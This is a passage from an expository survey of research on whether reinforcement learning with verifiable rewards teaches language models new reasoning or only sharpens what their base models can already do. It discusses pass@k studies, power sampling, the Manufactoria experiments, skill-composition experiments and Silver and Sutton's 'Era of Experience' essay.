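After a few attempts, the trained model has solved the only problem it can, and further attempts don't help. The base model keeps improving and overtakes it at the 35th attempt. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants a single answer.

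This happens with real problems too. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that a small model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

One possible explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of eight. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters and may make the rare solution even less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accordingly predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a fair chance of solving within 256.

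The narrowing takes time to appear. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on competition problems and tested it at intervals on problems it had not seen:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Of the six the researchers compared, three scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on these test problems and three slightly below. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap, so a lack of randomness can't be the full explanation.

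### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Crossing curves show that training lost some solutions, but it may also have added some. Checking this requires comparing the models problem by problem. On the AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a list of programming problems that Yue and colleagues published, the trained model failed on four problems that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

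They also used *perplexity* to measure how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's reasoning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so a low value means that a model predicts the text well. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 responses from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of its range on its own responses, which suggests that the trained model wrote the kind of text the base model was already most likely to write.

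A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity, which averages over tokens, can hide the decisions that matter. If three crucial tokens in a 600-token response each have a probability of 1% instead of near certainty, the base model is a million times less likely to write the response, but the perplexity rises by only about 2%.

Checking the reasoning by hand is a more direct test. The researchers read each model's successful attempts on the hardest problems it had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On the school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model had sound solutions for 5 of the 6 hard problems left, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. So the base model's rare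 successes were mostly genuine, at least in this small sample.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B can learn to solve more problems when the solutions come from outside. Yue and colleagues compared it with a version trained by *distillation*, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored clearly higher at every k, which is evidence against the idea that a network of this size is too small to learn new solutions.

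*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison by training two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the imitation-trained copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-trained copy solved fewer on four of them. On Minerva, reinforcement learning was ahead with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but behind with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

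Their main contribution was to count solutions gained and lost separately, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They covered mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic puzzles. Four of their comparisons give the general picture:

| Trained model | Questions both models solved | Gained in training | Lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
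| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes must be due to chance, since two runs of the same model would solve slightly different sets of questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and in every comparison losses outnumbered gains.

The largest effect by far was greater reliability on questions that both models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 96%, against 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 28%, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30%, while the starting model reached 40%.

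Still, ProRL, which had unusually long training, stayed ahead of its starting model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. By the definition used here, the additional solutions were out of the starting model's reach within that many attempts. The results are much stronger evidence that RLVR mostly sharpens the starting model than that it does nothing else.

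### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, it should be possible to get a similar improvement by sharpening the base model directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called *power sampling*. Where p(y) is the base model's probability of writing a complete response y, the method aims to draw responses in proportion to

p(y)^α

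With α set to 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no verifier and does not change the model.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can write three short answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and two begin with B and have 30% each. Low temperature compares the first tokens, 40% for A against 60% for B, and at the equivalent setting it chooses B 84% of the time. Power sampling compares complete answers, and it picks the one beginning with A 61% of the time. It can therefore avoid an opening that is likely overall but leads only to less likely answers.

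Nobody can calculate these proportions over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximated them by repeated rewriting. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends mainly on how likely each version is under the base model. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

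On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. The version trained with GRPO answered 78.5% correctly. Lowering the temperature alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and power sampling achieved nearly nine tenths. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. It beat the GRPO model when given several attempts per problem, and matched the base model when given many. It used about nine times as many tokens per answer.

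Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat GRPO on programming problems, but the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, and one had become worse at programming than its base model. The mathematics result is therefore stronger evidence for the sharpening view, though it comes from a benchmark that base models already handle fairly well.

### Lucky answers and noisy curves

The most common objection to this evidence is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that guesses better than random would succeed more often, which might explain its advantage over the RL-trained model at large k.

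In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescored the curves to remove such answers. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A second language model judged each piece of reasoning several times. The researchers combined these judgements in three ways, from accepting a solution if any judgement was favourable to requiring that all were, and checked some of the difficult cases by hand.

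They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. On two easier benchmarks the effect was small, because the base model could solve most of the problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

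This finding seriously challenges the claim that the base model already had the solutions. It also seems to conflict with the hand-checks by Yue and colleagues, which found that most of the base model's rare successes were sound. Those checks covered a smaller model and only six hard AIME problems, so both findings could be correct. The rescoring is also limited by its reliance on a language model to recognise good reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation, and the small number of models tested, in an earlier version of the paper.

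Programming should be a fairer test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing there as in mathematics, so lucky answers can't explain every crossing. But a crossing isn't inevitable. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained on both mathematics and code, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of a programming benchmark with up to 1,024 attempts.

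*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes counting a problem as solved only if a model gets it right in at least a fixed share of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems if the required share is 1% and neither if it is 50%. The trained model covers one problem at either threshold, so which model covers more depends on the threshold. A low threshold is more relevant to what reinforcement learning adds, because even a solution that the base model finds only once in a hundred attempts was possible without reinforcement learning.

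A separate problem is that many of the published crossings may be noise. Yang points out that the pass@k estimates for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so error bars drawn separately at each k can't establish that two curves cross. When he retested the four GRPO-trained models that Yue and colleagues used as their main examples, on a different set of 1,000 problems, all four curves visibly crossed. Three of the crossings failed his statistical test, and the fourth passed narrowly but failed after correction for the number of tests. His benchmarks did not include Minerva, so this doesn't directly contradict the 9-point gap there, but it shows that a visible crossing is weak evidence of a real one.

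The limit on response length also matters, because base models more often run out of tokens before giving an answer, and an unfinished attempt counts as wrong. For one model, Yang found no crossing with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000 on the same problems. The 8,000-token limit had therefore hidden a real loss for this model.

He then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems, which he had checked for overlap with one of the main training sets, and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model by about 2 points at k = 128, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. Each of the smaller models had stopped solving 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the starting model could solve. On these problems, the smaller models usually finished their reasoning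 normally but gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. With those problems excluded, the starting model no longer overtook either of them.

Training did not lower the overall solve rate on hard problems. Among problems that the starting model had solved just once in 128 attempts, the solve rate rose several-fold for many and dropped to zero for others. Yang's results thus support a milder version of the sharpening view, in which reinforcement learning can make a model lose solutions, but the loss is small and does not occur in every model.

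He also trained four copies of one small base model with GRPO and a fifth by imitating reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO copies fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the copy trained by imitation had solved 24 more. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that imitation can add solutions under conditions where reinforcement learning loses a few.

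### A few decisions

Power sampling had come close to GRPO on MATH-500, where the base model already solved half of the problems in one attempt. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling did not consistently recover any of this gain. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, but always taking the most likely token gave 13.3%. A model with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse with power sampling than without it.

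This is weaker evidence against sharpening than it first appears. Power sampling favours responses that are already likely under the base model, whereas reinforcement learning favours responses that a verifier has marked correct. On easy problems these are often the same responses. On hard problems the most likely response is usually wrong, so power sampling can make a rare correct solution rarer, while reinforcement learning makes it more common. Both methods could be described as sharpening. Power sampling also had trouble with long answers. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more of them ended in repetition.

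To find where the trained model's choices mattered, the researchers then ran both models on the same text. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and let the base model write everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, reproducing 35% of the gain. The word presumably leads the base model into a careful style of working that it had already learned from its training text, since the word itself contains no mathematics.

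The later choices contributed more, adding 5.2 points beyond the same opening. They were also hard to imitate. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, most of the additional gain disappeared. Rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut the score to less than half of the base model's. About three quarters of the useful replacements were ordinary words and changes of phrasing. The trained model seems to have learned what to write at particular moments, which no simple rule captured.

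Three results support the sharpening view. The base model wrote 96% of each successful solution, a single word recovered a third of the gain, and the base and trained models scored about the same with 256 attempts, at 61.6% and 61.4%. The evidence against it is that a few choices changed the course of whole solutions, and the base model did not reliably make those choices by itself. If a solution needs several of them in a row, its probability under the base model shrinks quickly, as it does for a Go plan that needs two unlikely moves.

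The combination of both models did best at 256 attempts, with 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model was not. This suggests that the trained model's choices allow more variety than the model shows, and that the loss of solutions may be a side effect of current training methods. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not show that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model. A token that is not the base model's first choice can still be a fairly likely second choice.

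### Small models and short training runs

All of these comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the training was brief. The longest run that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves lasted 450 steps, and Yang's lasted 100, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The comparisons also exclude the leading commercial models, because outsiders cannot sample their base models. A larger base model may have a greater number of rare solutions for training to build on, and in a longer run, learning to solve easier problems may eventually help the model solve harder ones.

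Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They suspect that the base model's knowledge both helps and restricts the search for solutions. A model without that knowledge would almost never get a reward, because it would have so many possible sentences to choose from. But the knowledge also keeps nearly every attempt close to familiar text, and attempts that stray far from it usually turn into nonsense and fail. The remedies they suggest include better exploration, larger-scale training, and tasks in which the model acts over several turns and gets feedback along the way.

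More steps of the same training may not be enough to expand the set of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues followed one model through 300 steps of the DAPO recipe. By step 30, it had gained 13 solutions and lost 22 on a set of olympiad problems. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5 and the losses had grown to 61.

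## The view that reinforcement learning can teach a language model what it could not do

The opposite view is prominent largely because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried, so it gave the model no worked examples. The prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. During training, the model's responses grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches.

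### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* claims that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. One sign it presents is a response from partway through training. The model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the problem. The other sign is a sudden rise in the model's use of "wait".

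Other researchers soon found the same behaviour in base models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including the words "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

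*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage, the word was almost absent after the main training on text. It became common only in a later stage of imitation that included examples of long reasoning, where it reached about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then roughly tripled that rate.

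The researchers also examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the habit. In 17 of them, the model hardly ever wrote "wait" afterwards, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that rise is an artefact of the prompt format, with which the base model scored badly.

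So R1-Zero's "aha moment" is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces new ways of reasoning. But the word "wait" is also a poor measure of what a model has learned, because large improvements happened without it in the same 18 runs. A better test would use a task that the starting model demonstrably cannot do.

### A puzzle language that no model had seen

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such a task from *Manufactoria*, a Flash game from 2010. Each robot in the game carries a tape of coloured squares, and the player designs a factory that must accept the robots whose tapes meet some condition and reject the rest. A factory has only two kinds of working part. A *puller* removes the first colour from the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and a *painter* adds a colour to the end.

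The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories, so no program in it could have been in a model's training data. Solutions to the original game existed only as pictures on old websites, and the researchers wrote new puzzles rather than reuse the game's. Their main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. They used 742 puzzles for training and 100 others for testing.

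The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles (128 per puzzle), so its average success rate is unlikely to have been higher than about one in 4,000.

The model did not improve when trained on a pass-or-fail reward, which was 1 if a program handled every test tape correctly and 0 otherwise. Every rollout in a group scored 0, so Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) had no training signal.

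Sun and colleagues next rewarded each program for the share of test tapes it handled correctly. This broke the tie, because a program that sorted 70% of the tapes now scored higher than one that sorted 50%. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. A likely reason is that a wrong program can earn a lot of partial credit. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

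The researchers succeeded when they used the two rewards in turn, starting with partial credit as a warm-up and then switching back to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved all 100 test puzzles. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*, a term that originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule.

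The model was making some progress during the long plateau. Each training step contained 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, a little over half of the steps would include at least one success. Each success made the model slightly more likely to write similar programs, and so to succeed again.

By the definition used here, these solutions were out of the base model's reach, at least within 128 attempts per puzzle. The failed pass-or-fail run strengthens the case, since it sampled another 768 attempts at every step and still produced too little to learn from. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do, but they are much weaker evidence of a strategy new to the human record. Although the programs were new, recognising a pattern is a textbook use of finite-state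 automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time, and Sun and colleagues note that building these factories resembles building such automata.

The method also failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution.

### Longer training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues presented ProRL, which is the longest-running attempt to make the same case with ordinary problems. They claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Sun and colleagues, the clearest gains came on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the starting model did poorly. Wu and colleagues' recount partly supports the claim, since ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle but lost more solutions than it gained overall.

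ProRL trained on a broad mixture of tasks, so it is difficult to tell why it improved on the tasks it did. Sun and colleagues suspect that such mixtures also hide the most interesting cases. A problem that the model never solves at first may need hundreds or thousands of steps of practice, but it rarely comes up in a large mixture. Even if the model learns to solve it, the benchmark average hardly changes.

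### Combining known skills

A model might also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 small functions that transform strings, such as one that removes repeated neighbouring letters and another that puts marks around each letter. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess from the names what they did.

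The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They gave it the definitions while it generated worked examples, then removed the definitions and trained it to imitate the correct examples. In the second stage, the prompts contained only the functions' names, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each function. For example, to evaluate func_15(func_16("aab")), it had to apply func_16, which shortens the string to "ab", and then func_15, which turns this into "«a»«b»". Applying the functions in the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

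The second stage had several versions, all tested on functions that the model had not practised combining. One version used *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model generates solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
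| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice on pairs carried over to chains of three and, to some extent, to longer ones. A model trained on both single functions and pairs reached about 15% on chains of four, up from 1%. Both the pairs and the reinforcement learning were necessary. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems did much worse than GRPO, perhaps partly because it only imitates successes, while GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely.

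The curves for repeated attempts also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, but on chains of five, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found only sharpening in part because they used problems base models could already solve, so training gave little incentive to learn anything else.

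The model's mistakes also changed. Before this training, most of its wrong answers on chains of three ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards, none did, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong. It still had plenty of room to improve. If a model applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would solve 73% of the chains of three.

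The skill also carried over to a different task. In *Countdown*, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks, but had not practised combining anything, solved 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on chains of string functions, with no further Countdown practice, raised this to 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

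One weakness of this experiment is that Llama had presumably already been trained on a lot of code, including nested function calls. The first stage, which drilled single functions, may have suppressed what Llama learned from that code, and reinforcement learning may then have restored it. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so the researchers knew everything in its training data. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward again produced solutions that the starting model rarely found, even with far more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved quickly and then stalled.

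*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a contrary result on problems that chain together several calculations in a finite number system. The reinforcement learning used chains of three to five parts. The model learned to solve these longer chains if it had first imitated some two-part examples. If it had imitated only single calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

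The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model could sometimes solve given enough attempts. A model that has never combined anything and starts with chains of three to five may get no successes to learn from. On this reading, reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills a long way, but only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start.

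According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. This matches the top row of the table above.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems in *Composition-RL*. They had noticed that a model soon solves much of its training set in every rollout, and so learns nothing more from those problems. After 50 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base was solving more than half of 12,000 problems in every rollout, and the share later settled at about 75%.

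The researchers made the old problems harder by linking them. If the answer to the first problem is 7 and the second contains the number 1, the new version calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The model now has to solve the first problem before it can start on the second. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 23.3% after ordinary training, 30.5% after training on linked pairs, and 37.9% after training that moved gradually from single problems to chains of three.

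Some of the improvement came from having more problems, since pairing gave Xu and colleagues about 199,000. With only 12,000 linked problems, accuracy was 27.3%. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model gained about 21 points from the linked problems, and it did just as well with the smaller set. All of these are single-attempt scores, so they show that linked problems are good practice, but not whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable.

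### Which combinations come first

Yuan and colleagues' functions form simple chains, in which each output goes into the next function, but many real problems branch. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied branching with Countdown, where every solution has a definite structure. They replaced the numbers in a solution with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes A/B + C, and treated each pattern as a separate way of combining operations.

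This let them distinguish solving longer problems from using new structures, two abilities that researchers often confuse. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

To test whether training could teach new structures, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway, first the three-number version and then its extensions. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely used them on puzzles that called for them, even with 512 times as much sampling as in training. Training mostly taught the model when to use a form it already had.

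Some structures were much harder than others. A standard puzzle asks for 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, and the solution is 8/(3 − 8/3). Anyone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 by something before working out that the something must be one third. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. The effect shows in how often the models' answers were correct when the last operation was a division:

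| Numbers before and after the final division | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three and one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Models learned the evenly balanced patterns first, and those that put most of the work after the division were the least reliable, especially in the smallest model. A model trained by imitation instead learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come from trial and error and not from the puzzles alone. This makes sense because an early choice that succeeds only after several further correct steps will seldom earn a reward by chance. In a preliminary study, Park and colleagues saw a similar preference for balanced structures in a model trained to write formal proofs.

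### Practice at the edge of a model's ability

If reinforcement learning needs some initial success to build on, a developer can look for the problems the model comes closest to solving. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this in three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each round, they gave the current model 256 attempts at every training problem to see which it solved easily, rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the current model could solve. The current model imitated these solutions, then trained with GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level.

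They applied the method to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two years of AIME problems and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the average score with 256 attempts, lowering it by 0.5 points from the starting models. The curriculum raised it by 9.8 points.

Counting individual problems gives a similar result. Across the five models, the starting models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 problems they had been able to solve before, which left 350 cases unsolved. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas losses were always larger in Wu and colleagues' comparisons.

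The first of two reasons for caution is that the starting scores look too low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Kou and colleagues measured 84.9% for a model of that name and 66.5% for its base model. Something about the test, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, probably lowered the starting models' scores, and they may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems. On those problems, reinforcement learning would only have taught them to cope with the test.

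Second, the curriculum includes imitation of a stronger model, and Wu and colleagues and Yang both found that such imitation can add solutions. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with imitating the worked solutions alone. A few dozen examples seem too few to account for the whole improvement, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

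### Where the gains stop

After their Manufactoria experiment, Sun and colleagues used a second set of problems to measure how far newly learned skills carry over. The task was to write a program that calculates where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon for a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems of six types, such as rotating containers and balls subject to gravity. They used a pass-or-fail reward from the start because the model could already solve a few of the problems.

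Performance again jumped after a long plateau, this time at around step 200. The trained model solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems, depending on the type, along with 50% to 75% of easy variants, 15% to 50% of medium ones and less than 10% of hard ones. Its success rate on combinations it had not practised, such as a moving container with gravity, rose from nearly zero to between 60% and 70%.

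The third kind of test required a qualitatively different approach. Its problems had special starting conditions, such as ones that make the ball repeat the same path forever, and the model's score on them stayed near zero.

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics problems from an overlapping team, gave similar results for new approaches and worse results for combinations of skills. After reinforcement learning, models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed a single skill they had practised, but usually failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

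Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because the pieces fit together mechanically. For example, a programmer can add gravity to a simulation without changing the code for the walls. In mathematics, someone can know two techniques without knowing how to use them on the same problem. That would also explain why Yuan and colleagues' nested functions went so well, since the notation shows which function to apply and when.

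Both teams borrowed their categories from Boden and call the problems that need a new approach transformative. The label is generous, because people already know how to solve these problems, and none requires an idea as new as Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. If small models fail even on these problems, that is evidence against expecting this kind of training to produce conceptual breakthroughs. But the bouncing-ball run lasted just 300 steps on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the Manufactoria run would also have looked like a failure if stopped after 300 steps of pass-or-fail training.

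### How much of the solution comes from people

A sceptic can object that the language models needed help to succeed in these cases. They had partial credit, carefully ordered exercises or worked solutions, whereas AlphaZero learned only from the results of its games. If people have to lead a model towards the answer, perhaps the discovery is theirs.

The objection is weakest for partial credit. In Manufactoria, the partial reward came from the same test tapes as the pass-or-fail reward, so it added no information about how to build a factory. The only difference was that a program that failed one test now scored higher than a program that failed them all. Nobody showed the model a correct program, and the complete solutions it eventually found came from its own attempts.

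Ordering the exercises takes more human knowledge. Sun and colleagues also tried to teach models the HAS puzzles without partial credit, by having them practise on easier families first. After some basic puzzles, one model practised on a family about matching repeated patterns, then solved nearly all of the HAS puzzles. Another practised on a family about as difficult, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, but it never got beyond a low success rate on HAS. To pick the right family, someone had to see that HAS is also about matching patterns, which is already a good part of the idea behind the solution.

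Worked solutions are the most direct kind of help. Cai and colleagues' models had to solve the test problems themselves, but a teacher supplied the ways of reasoning they started with. Such examples can bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one, but they offer much less to the strongest available model, because it has no stronger teacher to write them.

The reply that the model still finds the solution itself is therefore convincing for the main Manufactoria result and for Yuan and colleagues' longer chains, but only partly convincing for the curriculum study. The difference matters most for problems that nobody has solved. A developer can still give partial credit on such a problem if there is a way to measure how close an attempt came, but can't know in advance which easier problems would prepare the model to solve it.

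## The view that systems should learn from their own experience instead of human data

The language models that learned to build Manufactoria factories or to chain functions together were first trained on a huge amount of human text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who invented several basic methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, expect such training to matter less over time. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the data agents generate by acting in the world will eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems. Sutton is more critical of language models when speaking for himself than in this joint essay, and Silver has since founded a company that plans to use no human data.

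### What human data cannot supply

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating humans has two limits. Developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. And no amount of human data contains a theorem or technology that nobody has thought of.

Human feedback has a related limit. If an expert reads an agent's proposals and picks the best one, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. A person can still supply such a reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of only reading the recipe. For a health assistant, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and activity. A neural network could choose and weigh these signals to suit the user's goal, and adjust its choices according to how satisfied the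 user is.

They also want agents to keep learning. A chatbot usually carries little over from one conversation to the next, whereas their agent would learn from a single stream of actions and observations lasting months or years. It could then take steps that bring no immediate benefit, as a person does when learning a language. To plan these steps, it would learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of its actions.

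Their most ambitious claim is that experience could free an agent from human ways of thinking. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these frameworks by testing ideas against the world. But the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had first learned it from their predecessors, so the example supports adding experience to inherited knowledge at least as well as it supports learning from experience alone.

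"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by Silver and Sutton, allows systems to start from human data. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Another is DeepSeek's R1, which started from a base model. On this view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is an early step in the right direction, because a verifier checks the result and no expert has to guess at it. Silver and Sutton also say that reinforcement learning centred on human data cannot take agents beyond existing human knowledge. That claim is too strong if it covers every system that starts from human data, because AlphaGo Master started that way and beat professional players.

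### Sutton's case against language models

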